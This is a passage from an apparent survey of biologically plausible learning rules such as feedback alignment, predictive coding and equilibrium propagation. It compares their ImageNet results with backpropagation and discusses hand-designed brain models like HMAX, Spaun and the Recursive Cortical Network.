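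The example is unusually harsh. Feedback is useful from the start if eᵀWBe is positive on average, meaning the feedback signal points within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send. With one hidden unit, the two signals can only agree or be exact opposites. With many hidden units, random feedback starts out at about 90 degrees, so it is mostly useless rather than harmful. The angle soon shrinks, though it never reached zero in the team's simulations, and *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* reports that the method performs worse as layers are added. Feedback alignment also assumes that something delivers a signed error to each hidden neuron without disturbing what the neuron is computing.

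The backward weights could also learn. David Zipser and David Rumelhart proposed changing each forward weight and its backward partner by the same amount, which keeps them equal if they start equal. In the example they start 3 apart, at −2 and +1, so identical changes alone would keep them 3 apart. If both weights also decay by 1% at each step, the difference shrinks by 1% each time and eventually disappears. Weight transport therefore looks solvable, though the network still needs some way to give the paired synapses the same changes.

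Target propagation sends back a desired activity instead of an error. It uses a backward function g that approximately undoes the forward step:

ĥ = g(t)
Δw₁ = η · (ĥ − h) · x

The forward step multiplies by −2, so g divides by −2, and the target of 1 becomes a hidden target of −0.5. The hidden unit is at 0.5, so w₁ falls. If w₁ reaches −0.5, the output is correct with no change to w₂. Backpropagation multiplies the output error by w₂ and target propagation divides it by w₂, so in this network they change w₁ in the same direction but by different amounts. Target propagation assumes that the brain has already learned a good g for every layer. A layer that discards information has no exact inverse, so its g can only be a guess.

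### Letting the network settle

Predictive coding gets the error to the hidden layer by letting the activity of the whole network adjust. Each unit has a partner that measures the difference between the unit's activity and what the layer below predicts for it. In the example there are two such differences, and the network changes its activity to reduce their combined squares, which modellers call its energy:

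ε₁ = h − w₁x
ε₂ = y − w₂h
E = ½ε₁² + ½ε₂²

With only the input fixed, the network settles at h = 0.5 and y = −1, the same answer as before, and both differences are zero. To learn, it holds the output at the target, y = 1. The hidden unit now moves until the two pressures on it balance, which happens when:

ε₁ = w₂ · ε₂

Solving this gives h = −0.3, ε₂ = 0.4 and ε₁ = −0.8. The balance condition has the same form as the backward step of backpropagation, but the network satisfies it without a separate backward pass. The weight w₁ then falls, changing by Δw₁ = η · ε₁ · x, a Hebbian product of two signals at the synapse. Whittington and Bogacz (2017) worked out this use of predictive coding, which had been a model of cortical processing, in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*.

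The same plasticity rule can run all the time, because the differences disappear when there is no target. But the model needs time to settle, feedback weights that match the forward ones, and an error neuron for every ordinary neuron. In their later review, Whittington and Bogacz say there is no evidence for such one-to-one wiring in the cortex. Some newer models put the error in a branch of the neuron itself, and Max and colleagues use two loosely connected populations of neurons of different sizes.

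Equilibrium propagation, from Scellier and Bengio (2017), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, also lets a network settle, but twice. In the first phase it reduces its energy E with the output free. In the second, it reduces an augmented energy that includes a small share β of the output cost C:

F = E + βC
Δw = −(η/β) · (∂E/∂w in the second phase − ∂E/∂w in the first)

The added term nudges the output slightly towards the target, and feedback connections carry the nudge to earlier layers. Scellier and Bengio's method can use any suitable energy, including the one above. With C = ½(y − t)², a small nudge lowers the hidden activity by about 4β, and dividing by β gives Δw₁ = −4η, the same change that backpropagation makes. Equilibrium propagation doesn't need a special circuit for errors, since the same kind of settling produces the output and propagates the error. It needs symmetric connections in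 its standard form, a signal that marks the phase, and synapses that retain information from the first phase during the second.

An older relative of this method weakens the link between each pair of active units while the network is predicting and strengthens it once the correct answer is present. Randall O'Reilly, who developed Leabra, showed that this contrastive rule approximates a version of backpropagation for networks with feedback. Since Leabra already had this kind of error-driven learning, the first proposed explanation must be that the available rules were too slow or not accurate enough for networks to benefit from many layers.

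### Errors that arrive late

Learning is also hard for a brain because the result of an action often comes well after the activity that caused it. Engineers train networks on sequences with backpropagation through time, which stores the state of every unit at every time step and works backwards through the record. In the 2020 review, Lillicrap and colleagues doubt that neurons could keep such a record, and suspect that the cortex relies on approximations such as eligibility traces.

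An eligibility trace is a fading memory, held at a synapse, of how much that synapse has recently influenced its neuron. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, combined such traces with a learning signal in a method called e-prop. *Astrocyte-gated multi-timescale plasticity for online continual learning in deep spiking neural networks* gives a simple form of it for the synapse from neuron j to neuron i:

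∂L/∂wᵢⱼ ≈ Σₜ Lᵢ[t] · eᵢⱼ[t]
eᵢⱼ[t+1] = λ · eᵢⱼ[t] + ψᵢ[t] · sⱼ[t]

Lᵢ is the learning signal that reaches neuron i, eᵢⱼ is the trace, λ sets how slowly the trace fades, and sⱼ is 1 when neuron j fires and 0 otherwise. The factor ψ replaces the slope f′ because a spike either happens or doesn't, so it has no usable slope. Modellers substitute a smooth curve.

Suppose the input in the two-weight example leaves a trace of 1, λ is 0.9, and the error arrives three steps later, when the trace has faded to about 0.73. If the learning signal is the correct +4, the estimated gradient is about +2.9 and w₁ falls. If the signal comes through a fixed feedback weight of +1, the estimate is about −1.5 and w₁ rises. The trace handles the delay but can't correct a learning signal with the wrong sign, so e-prop still needs copied weights or a random broadcast to supply that signal. E-prop also ignores some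 of the ways one spike affects later ones through other neurons.

### Does the brain approximate gradients?

Many researchers take these rules as evidence that the brain could be doing something close to gradient descent. Lillicrap and colleagues argue in *Backpropagation and the brain* that feedback connections change the activity of earlier neurons, and that these differences in activity can serve as error signals. They show in the supplement that if the output moves slightly towards the target, and the feedback weights are well trained, the layer below changes as backpropagation prescribes. Max and colleagues argue for the same idea on the grounds that neurons that respond to a mismatch between expectation and input are found in many brain areas and several species, and that backpropagation is the most efficient known way to use errors in a network with many layers. Their argument is suggestive,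 but a mismatch response could also serve attention or perception without training anything.

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose that the brain learns by a different principle from backpropagation, which they call prospective configuration. The network first settles into the activity it should have produced, and the synapses then change to make that activity permanent. Earlier researchers had treated this shift in activity as a nuisance and kept it tiny so that their models would match backpropagation. Song and colleagues argue that the shift makes learning efficient.

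In the two-weight network, backpropagation first raises w₂ because the hidden activity is positive and the output is too low. But changes to w₁ will soon turn that activity negative, which makes the increase in w₂ a mistake. With small steps, w₂ climbs from −2 to about −1.94 and then has to come all the way back. In the predictive coding version, the hidden activity moves to −0.3 before any weight changes. The update to w₂ is therefore η × 0.4 × −0.3, a small decrease that suits the activity w₁ will soon produce.

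Song and colleagues give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but can't hear the water because its ear is injured. Backpropagation weakens the shared connections behind both expectations, so the bear is also less likely to expect the smell of salmon next time. Prospective configuration weakens the expectation of hearing water while strengthening the connections to the expectation of smelling salmon.

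Evidence for prospective configuration in people includes an experiment in which participants moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. The force pushed one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, some trials paired the red background with the push that had gone with blue. After such a trial, participants changed how they moved on the next blue trial, even though they had just seen red. A small network with prospective configuration reproduced this, because the push reactivated the hidden unit for the blue context. Backpropagation did not change that unit's connections, because the unit had been inactive. The model also matched brain scans from a gambling task in which a loss on one option raised the value people gave to the other.

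These results are evidence against plain backpropagation in a small feedforward network, but less clearly against gradient approximation in general. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between the two theories, and abstract models in which people first infer the context had already explained the data. A brain could infer the context with one mechanism and train its synapses with another.

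The strongest direct evidence comes from an experiment published in *Nature* in February 2026 and described in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*. Mice earned a sugary reward by controlling eight to ten of their own neurons through a brain-computer interface. Some of these neurons had to become more active and others less, so the researchers knew in advance which way each one should change. The two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input. When the researchers suppressed those signals, the mice failed to learn.

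That result is hard to reconcile with a brain that learns only from broadcast rewards, but it doesn't favour Lillicrap's view or Song's, because both require signals tailored to individual neurons. The two views are also closer than they sound. In the predictive coding network above, nudging the output slightly gives the same weight changes as backpropagation, and holding it firmly at the target gives prospective configuration. Song and colleagues note that the weight changes also match backpropagation if the network has only just begun to settle. The two sides still disagree about how far activity moves before the synapses change. Max and colleagues, whose model allows either, cite a recent analysis of recordings from living animals that is consistent with the error strongly influencing activity, which favours Song's view.

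An AI designer could use any of these rules without knowing which one the brain uses. The designer would care more about whether the error signal stays accurate after passing through dozens of layers, and nobody can test that in a network with two weights.

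## How well brain-plausible learning rules perform at scale

Researchers usually test whether an error signal stays accurate through many layers by training networks to classify pictures. The easiest standard test is MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Spaun learned to read. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has 1.28 million larger photographs of a thousand kinds. Handwritten 7s look much alike, so a network can do well on MNIST by comparing each digit with a rough template. Photographs of birds or trucks vary far more, and a network needs several layers of learned features to recognise them. A learning rule that assigns credit badly can therefore do well on MNIST and still fail on ImageNet.

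### The first test on ImageNet

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed was the first such test on ImageNet. They compared backpropagation with feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, and with several versions of target propagation, which sends back desired activities.

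The main version, difference target propagation, corrects for a backward function g that is only roughly right. In the notation of the two-weight network, it sets the hidden target to:

ĥ = g(t) + [h − g(y)]

When the output y already equals the target t, the hidden target equals the hidden unit's current activity h, so a poor g does no damage. But the published method still used backpropagation to set the target for the last hidden layer. Bartunov and colleagues removed this step in a simplified version, but this created a new problem. With ten possible labels, the output layer has only ten possible targets, which provide very little information about any particular picture for training a layer of a thousand units.

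They also removed weight sharing. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image, and nothing in the brain is known to keep distant synapses equal. In their "locally connected" networks, each unit still takes input from a small patch, but each patch has its own weights. The table gives the percentage of test images each network misclassified, with an ordinary convolutional network in the last row for comparison.

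| Learning rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified difference target propagation | 1.98 | 46.63 | 99.28 |
| Difference target propagation | 1.52 | 39.47 | 98.34 |
| Feedback alignment | 1.26 | 37.44 | 93.08 |
| Backpropagation | 1.17 | 32.41 | 71.79 |
| Backpropagation with weight sharing | 1.01 | 31.87 | 63.93 |

Feedback alignment trailed backpropagation by 0.09 percentage points on MNIST, 5 on CIFAR-10 and 21 on ImageNet. The simplified target propagation network learned almost nothing on ImageNet, where its error rate was close to the 99.9% expected from random guessing. On CIFAR-10, backpropagation reduced the training error to 0.83%, while feedback alignment's was still 17.46%. Feedback alignment's main difficulty was fitting the training pictures, as one would expect if its error signals were inaccurate.

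Bartunov and colleagues picked network designs that suited difference target propagation and searched separately for good settings for each rule, so the setup did not favour backpropagation. Two members of the team, Geoffrey Hinton and Timothy Lillicrap, had long argued that the brain might approximate backpropagation, and Lillicrap had introduced feedback alignment. The team called its results "largely negative".

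The ImageNet networks were weak, however. Networks without weight sharing need so much memory that the team had to use narrower layers, and even with backpropagation they misclassified 72% of the images. The poor results may therefore reflect the networks as well as the learning rules.

Bartunov and colleagues also considered the objection that the brain has evolved structure and many kinds of plasticity, so the failure of a learning rule alone on photographs might be weak evidence about the brain. They replied that people learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution, which suggests that the brain has a powerful general learning rule. Even if the objection holds for neuroscience, it matters less to an AI designer, who needs a rule that works in the network being built.

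### Sharing only the signs of the weights

Later in 2018, Xiao, Chen and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets*. They tested sign-symmetry, a rule that Bartunov and colleagues had not tested. It sends errors back through weights that have the same signs as the forward weights but not necessarily the same sizes. In the two-weight network, w₂ is −2 and the output error is −2, so backpropagation would deliver an error of +4 to the hidden unit. With a backward weight of −1, sign-symmetry delivers +2, so w₁ moves in the right direction at half the speed.

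Xiao and colleagues used standard convolutional networks. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcuts between layers, misclassified 90.52% of ImageNet pictures when trained with feedback alignment, 37.91% with sign-symmetry and 33.14% with backpropagation. Sharing only the signs closed about 92% of the gap between feedback alignment and backpropagation. In a modified version of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, sign-symmetry did slightly better than backpropagation, with an error rate of 47.57% against 49.15%. It fell somewhat further behind backpropagation on the harder task of finding and labelling several objects in one scene.

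Xiao and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Bartunov and colleagues to the new rule, the larger networks that weight sharing allows, and the use of backpropagation for the last layer in some runs. Their figures suggest that the rule mattered most. Moving from Bartunov and colleagues' small locally connected network to ResNet-18 more than halved backpropagation's error rate, but lowered the error rate of feedback alignment in every layer only from 93% to 91%. Using backpropagation for the last layer reduced that to 73%.

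Sign-symmetry gives up some biological plausibility to reach this accuracy. The simulation copied the signs of the forward weights to the backward weights at every step. In a brain, each forward connection would need a backward partner of the same sign. Xiao and colleagues suggest that chemical signals could guide growing axons into such pairs, but the signs would then have to stay fixed during learning. Sign-symmetry also keeps the separate backward pass and the positive and negative errors that neuroscientists object to. It is backpropagation with approximate backward weights, and its success suggests that most of the precision in those weights is unnecessary.

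### Predictive coding with more than a hundred layers

Much of the progress since the two 2018 studies has come from predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, in which the network's activity settles before its weights change. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers, which they believe was a record depth for any local rule.

They found two obstacles to depth. The first, which also affects backpropagation, is that changes in signal strength compound across layers. If every layer shrinks its signal by 10%, the signal is about 700,000 times weaker after 128 layers, and if every layer amplifies it by 10%, it grows about 200,000-fold. The second comes from settling, the process in which the network looks for the activities with the lowest energy. In a deep network, the energy surface becomes a long, narrow valley, so steps small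 enough not to bounce between the steep sides make very slow progress along the floor.

Innocenti and colleagues fixed only the first problem. They multiplied the signal from each hidden layer by 1/√(NL), where N is the number of units in a layer and L the number of layers, and added shortcuts that carry activity past each layer. These changes made training stable. The valley remained narrow, but the network started much closer to the bottom. Accuracy still fell when they allowed the network only one step to settle.

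The 128-layer predictive coding networks trained by Innocenti and colleagues reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the training data, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, in fewer than 15. It is hard to tell from these scores whether the extra layers learned anything useful, because a much shallower fully connected network trained by backpropagation reached 98.5% on MNIST in tests by Bartunov and colleagues. Innocenti and colleagues showed that very deep predictive coding networks can be trained, but left larger datasets and efficiency comparisons to later work.

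### Equilibrium propagation reaches ImageNet

*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) then trained a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet. The network got 33.81% of the pictures wrong, compared with 32.35% for the same network trained by backpropagation. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 13.23% of the pictures, compared with 12.20% with backpropagation. AlexNet's error on this top-5 measure was 15.3% in 2012.

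Part of the improvement came from a better estimate of the gradient. In equilibrium propagation, the nudge to the output has to be large enough to reach the first layer, and that makes the estimate inexact. In the two-weight network, the true gradient for w₁ is +4. With the nudge strength that Kerjan and colleagues used on ImageNet, β = 0.05, the estimates are:

output nudged towards the target: 4 / (1 + 5β) = 3.20
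output nudged away from the target: 4 / (1 − 5β) = 5.33
average of the two: 4.27

Averaging the two directions cancels most of the error. The best ImageNet result used this two-sided method, which dates from 2021 but had not been applied to predictive coding before. One reason may be that a brain would have to compare two separate states of the same network. Choosing one direction at random for each picture avoids the comparison, and the errors still tend to cancel over many pictures. This version gave a top-5 error of 14.02%.

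Training took much longer with equilibrium propagation than with backpropagation. On one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, the two-sided method took 18 days and the random method 10 days, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation. The two-sided method took 12 times as long as backpropagation for a slightly worse result, although Kerjan and colleagues think better software would speed up equilibrium propagation.

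The disadvantage probably grows with depth. Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of settling steps was about the number of layers, and Innocenti and colleagues also used one step per hidden layer. Each step updates the whole network, whereas backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass at any depth. If the ratio of training times grew in proportion to depth, a hundred-layer network would take about 120 times as long to train as with backpropagation. This is a crude extrapolation from a single network. Kerjan and colleagues also cite a reformulation of predictive coding that made simulations over a hundred times faster. A brain's neurons can all settle at once, but Bartunov and colleagues doubted that even a brain has time to settle, because an animal often has to act immediately.

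The table gives top-1 errors on ImageNet, the percentage of pictures for which the network's first guess was wrong. Only comparisons within a row are controlled.

| Rule and network | Error with the rule | Error with backpropagation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment, locally connected | 93.08 | 71.79 | Bartunov and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment, ResNet-18 | 90.52 | 33.14 | Xiao and colleagues |
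| Sign-symmetry, ResNet-18 | 37.91 | 33.14 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Sign-symmetry, modified AlexNet | 47.57 | 49.15 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Equilibrium propagation, ten-layer network | 33.81 | 32.35 | Kerjan and colleagues |

The last network is only partly brain-like, because it shares weights between positions and its settling equations use the forward weights in reverse. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dendritic Localized Learning*, conclude that most alternatives to backpropagation either leave some of the main biological objections unanswered or perform worse. The ImageNet results fit this conclusion, since the most accurate rules keep some of the features that made backpropagation biologically implausible.

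### Forward-only learning and language

Learning rules that use no backward signal remain far behind. Forward-only methods show the network both correct and incorrect pairs of picture and label, and train each layer to respond differently to the two. *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (2026) describes a forward-only method whose rule is equivalent to a form of Hebbian learning under certain conditions. A five-layer version that ran for 25 time steps reached 95% on MNIST, about the same as Spaun in 2012.

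E-prop, which uses fading traces at each synapse to handle delayed errors, has a more varied record. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how different networks learn, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) report that e-prop narrowed the gap to backpropagation through time, but did not close it, in recognising speech sounds, accumulating evidence before a decision, and playing two Atari games, Pong and Fishing Derby. They add that no network trained with e-prop has matched a mainstream transformer at modelling language.

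Some language systems learn without backpropagation, but they differ in kind from large language models. *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025) presents one built from simulated brain areas, in each of which only a limited number of neurons can fire at once. Its designers chose the areas and the pathways between them to agree with evidence about how people process language. They offer it as a hypothesis about the human language system, with predictions that researchers could test using brain scans. A large language model learns to continue almost any text, and a system like this does not show whether its learning rule could support that.

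Kerjan, Høier and Scellier also trained a transformer variant with equilibrium propagation and presented the work at a 2026 workshop. The method is therefore not confined to image networks, but training a frontier model would be much harder.

### Spiking networks trained with gradients

A more direct test of the learning-rule explanation is to keep the spiking neurons and train them with gradients. This is difficult, as it is for e-prop, because a spike has no usable slope. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage reaches 1, and one incoming spike through a weight of 0.9 raises the voltage to 0.9. The neuron stays silent when it should have fired, so its output error is −1. A slightly larger weight would still leave the neuron below threshold, so its output would not change. The slope is therefore zero, backpropagation multiplies the error by zero, and the weight never changes.

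A surrogate gradient replaces that slope with a made-up one during the backward pass only. A simple choice is:

ψ(V) = max(0, 1 − |V − 1|)

At V = 0.9, ψ is 0.9, so the gradient becomes −1 × 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight rises by 0.18 to 1.08, and the neuron fires the next time. The forward pass still uses real spikes. Because a spiking neuron's voltage also depends on earlier input, training relies on backpropagation through time. The method therefore brings back the features of backpropagation that neuroscientists find least believable.

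Al Mubasher and Awad compare spiking networks trained with surrogate gradients to networks that learn by spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a local rule that changes a synapse according to the order in which the neurons on either side fire. Both use the same leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, so their neurons are equally realistic. Only the spiking networks trained with surrogate gradients scale, and large ones are generally trained this way on graphics processors, even when they will later run on brain-inspired chips.

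Another method trains an ordinary network with backpropagation and then converts it into a spiking one. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, the conversion method SpikeZIP-TF reached 83.82% accuracy on ImageNet, well above any network in the table. Early conversions needed two or three thousand time steps to classify a picture, and recent ones need about eight. Conversion shows that a network can classify photographs accurately while communicating by spikes, but it doesn't show how well a network can learn with spikes, because the learning happens before the conversion.

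These results count strongly against the idea that spikes themselves held brain-based systems back. They provide less evidence about the designs of Spaun or Leabra, because converted networks usually keep the layers of a conventional deep network and change only how the units communicate. A closer test would take a system with named brain areas, train all of its connections with gradients, and measure how many new tasks it could learn.

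### How much the missing learning rule explains

If the learning-rule explanation is right, brain-plausible rules should do well on hard tasks to the extent that they assign credit as accurately as backpropagation. The ImageNet results support this. Feedback alignment, whose random feedback weights carry almost no information about the forward weights at the start, learned little. Giving the feedback weights the correct signs recovered most of the lost accuracy, and a close estimate of the gradient recovered nearly all of it. Innocenti and colleagues proved that in a simplified predictive coding network without nonlinear units, the weight changes become those of backpropagation as the layers become much wider than the network is deep.

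Before 2018, designers of brain-based systems therefore had no brain-plausible learning rule that had been shown to train a deep network on a task as hard as ImageNet. They could easily have missed the problem, because brain-plausible rules performed nearly as well as backpropagation on MNIST.

Brain-plausible learning rules probably suffered from too little engineering as well as a missing principle. Scellier and Bengio published equilibrium propagation in 2017, and it took nine years to reach ImageNet. The changes in between were mostly engineering, such as the two-sided estimate, a better order for updating the layers and a different score to minimise. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, Kerjan and colleagues found that replacing squared error with cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability, cut the error from 70.8% to 60.0%.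 With either score, the choice between equilibrium propagation and backpropagation changed the error by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Thousands of researchers had spent years finding good settings for backpropagation, while a much smaller group worked on alternative rules.

Al Mubasher and Awad still regard a scalable local rule as the central open problem. They say they would revise that view if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full-size ImageNet, or on GPT-class language models, with comparable computing power. Equilibrium propagation has come within 1.5 percentage points of backpropagation on ImageNet, but it doesn't meet their standard because it took 12 times as long to train and they classify it as an approximate gradient method, separate from local plasticity.

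A brain-like rule would be worth using despite greater drawbacks if it learned from fewer examples or forgot less. Kerjan and colleagues' results show no sign of better data efficiency. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object, the learning curves for equilibrium propagation and backpropagation had the same shape, and on ImageNet both rules used 50 passes through the data. None of the ImageNet comparisons trained a network on one task after another, so they did not test continual learning. The most accurate rules are unlikely to do much better than backpropagation in either respect, because a rule that makes almost the same weight changes will need about as many examples and overwrite old memories in about the same way.

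A rule that departs further from the gradient has more room to improve on it. Song and colleagues claim this advantage for prospective configuration, in which activity moves a long way before the weights change, but the evidence described earlier came from small networks. On larger tasks, small disturbances that stay close to the gradient have so far worked better. When Kerjan and colleagues moved the output a fixed fraction of the way to the target, instead of nudging it down the slope of the loss, the network did as well on CIFAR-100 but clearly worse on the small-image version of ImageNet. Their push was still gentle, so the result does not show whether Song's stronger version would work at scale.

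The lack of a good learning rule therefore explains much of why brain-based systems could not use many layers, but less about how they would have performed if they could. The networks that equilibrium propagation and sign-symmetry trained so well were standard deep learning designs, which used convolutions and ordinary training data and had no modules assigned to particular brain areas. These results show that deep learning can work with a more brain-like learning rule, but nobody has yet shown that a good learning rule makes a brain-like architecture broadly capable.

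## Hand-designed structure against learned structure

The second proposed explanation for the gap is that designers fixed by hand what brain-based systems should have learned. A better learning rule improves only the parts of a system that are learned, and in many brain-based systems those parts were small because the designers had already decided what each region or module should compute.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

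The best-known statement of this view comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws on 70 years of AI research. His argument has four premises:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within slightly longer than a typical research project.
2. Building human knowledge into a system improves its results in the short term.
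3. In the long run the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder to use extra computation.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery and leave the discoveries to the machine. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

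Sutton chose these cases, and he does not look for ones in which built-in knowledge kept helping. His example from computer vision is a partial exception. He writes that modern networks dropped hand-made features such as edge detectors but kept convolution, which is itself built-in knowledge about images. The history supports building in less knowledge, but it doesn't show that researchers should build in none.

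The third premise is the one that threatens brain models, because a module with a fixed function can't improve with more data. Sutton was mostly criticising researchers who built in their ideas about how they themselves think. Designers of brain-based systems took their structure from anatomy and recordings, which could be right where introspection is wrong, but a fixed module would still have this limit. The fourth premise could favour brain-like AI, because if the cortex learns by some general procedure, copying it would be the kind of method Sutton recommends. His argument is therefore stronger against copying what brain regions do than against copying how they learn.

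### The Neocognitron and convolutional networks

Vision is a fairly good test, because brain modellers and deep learning researchers built networks with almost the same layout. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had described simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a feature such as an edge at a particular position, and complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) turned their description into a network. Its S-cells detect features, and all the S-cells in one "plane" detect the same feature at different positions. Each C-cell takes input from a small group of S-cells and responds if any of them is strongly active. The network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells several times.

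Fukushima did not choose the features by hand. For each picture, the program selected the S-cells that responded most strongly and strengthened their inputs:

Δa = q · c · u

Here a is the strength of a connection, u is the activity of the cell that feeds it, c is a fixed factor that shrinks with distance from the centre of the patch, and q sets the speed of learning. The other S-cells in the plane then received the same change. The program used no labels, and the connections from S-cells to C-cells never changed.

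Nine years later, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network to read digits from US postal codes. They called its layers reminiscent of the Neocognitron, with the notable difference that they used backpropagation. Their first hidden layer had four maps of 576 units. Each unit took input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so it needed 25 weights and one adjustable constant:

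without shared weights: 4 × 576 × 26 = 59,904 parameters
with shared weights: 4 × 26 = 104 parameters

The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters. After three days of training and testing on a workstation, it misclassified 3.4% of the test digits.

The two networks both had small input patches, shared weights, and alternating layers for detection and pooling (combining the responses from nearby positions). They differed in learning rule, use of labels, training data, hardware and unit equations, and the two teams did not use a common test. Because the Neocognitron also learned its features, the comparison is better evidence about learning from errors than about hand design.

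A closer test of hand design comes from Le Cun's laboratory. Its earlier postal-code reader, which Denker, Gardner and colleagues describe in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, combined neural networks with classical techniques and used hand-chosen constants for the connections in its first few layers. It already had a very low error rate on the digits it did not reject as unclassifiable. The later network needed much less engineering. Le Cun and colleagues fed it images instead of lists of features, let it learn every layer, and reported early signs that the same method would work for letters.

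They also defended the structure they kept, arguing that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have had far too many parameters to generalise from fewer than 10,000 training digits. The network could learn its own features from so little data only because its designers had already fixed how its units were connected.

### HMAX

HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio introduced in 1999, has the same alternating layers. *Top-Down Feedback in an HMAX-Like Cortical Model of Object Perception* places it in the same family as the Neocognitron and Le Cun's networks. Its first layer detects edges at several orientations and scales. Later S layers compare the picture with stored templates, and C layers keep only the highest response in each neighbourhood. If a template's responses at four neighbouring positions are 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, the C unit outputs 0.9,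 and still does if the object shifts slightly within the neighbourhood.

*Invariant visual object recognition* explains that the standard model takes its templates from randomly chosen examples, without supervision. A separate classifier then learns to name objects from the final layer. In 2013, choosing templates this way looked like one reasonable option among several. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013), from Poggio's group, notes that the weights in such models could imitate cells in the visual cortex, come from training images or random numbers, or be learned by backpropagation, and that all these models work very similarly once trained.

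In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared 37 models. These included HMAX, which was designed to imitate the visual system, and a deep convolutional network trained on labelled photographs to name objects. They measured how well each model sorted objects into categories and how closely its responses resembled those of the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the region that supports object recognition in primates. The better a model performed, the more it resembled IT cortex, and the deep network resembled it more closely than HMAX or any other model did.

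The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the deep network also had more layers and far more data. But it weakens the common argument that designing structure by hand to match the brain's known wiring is the best way to arrive at the brain's solution.

### How Spaun gets its weights

Spaun shows hand design most clearly, because its builders had to decide what each group of neurons should compute. They used a method called the Neural Engineering Framework. A group of neurons represents a value x, such as a position in a list, and each neuron i fires at a rate aᵢ(x) that depends on that value. The designers choose a function f(x) that the group should pass on. A computer then finds a set of numbers called decoders, dᵢ, that minimise the squared error:

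Σₓ [f(x) − Σᵢ dᵢ aᵢ(x)]²

This is ordinary least squares, the method that fits a line to points on a graph. Suppose x can be −1, 0 or 1, and a group has two neurons with firing rates a₁ = 1 + x and a₂ = 1 − x. To double x, the computer finds the decoders d₁ = 1 and d₂ = −1, which give −2, 0 and 2. To square x, the best decoders it can find are ⅓ and ⅓, which give ⅔ for every x. Two such neurons can't compute a square, so designers use larger groups whose neurons start firing at different values of x.

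The last step turns decoders into connection weights. Each neuron j in the next group has an encoder eⱼ, which sets the values it responds to, and a gain gⱼ, which sets how strongly it responds:

wⱼᵢ = gⱼ · eⱼ · dᵢ

Least squares finds good weights for 2.5 million neurons without sending an error through many layers, so Spaun's builders largely avoided the credit assignment problem. But someone has to supply every function f. To add multiplication to Spaun's eight tasks, the designers would have to choose how to represent the two numbers, work out which functions combine them, and write new rules for Spaun's model of the basal ganglia, which controls where information goes next. They could reuse the existing memory and arm, as several of the eight tasks do, but more data would not produce the new ability. Even when Spaun learns from reward, it only chooses among actions that its designers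 supplied.

The part of Spaun that reads digits is an exception, because the team first trained it as a deep network on images. They relied on learning where they could not write down the function themselves.

### The Recursive Cortical Network

Hand-built structure can be very effective when data are scarce. In 2017, Dileep George and colleagues at Vicarious, a Californian AI company, published the Recursive Cortical Network in *Science*. Its design drew on several findings about the visual cortex. The model represented an object's outline separately from its surface, used sideways connections to keep outlines continuous, and used feedback to match lines to objects when several overlapped.

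George's team tested it on CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters that websites used to keep out bots. It solved about two-thirds of the puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA after training on a few clean examples of each character. Security researchers considered a CAPTCHA broken if a program could solve 1% of its puzzles. A convolutional network solved more of them, but only after training on millions of labelled images. Its accuracy also fell steeply when the team moved the letters slightly further apart.

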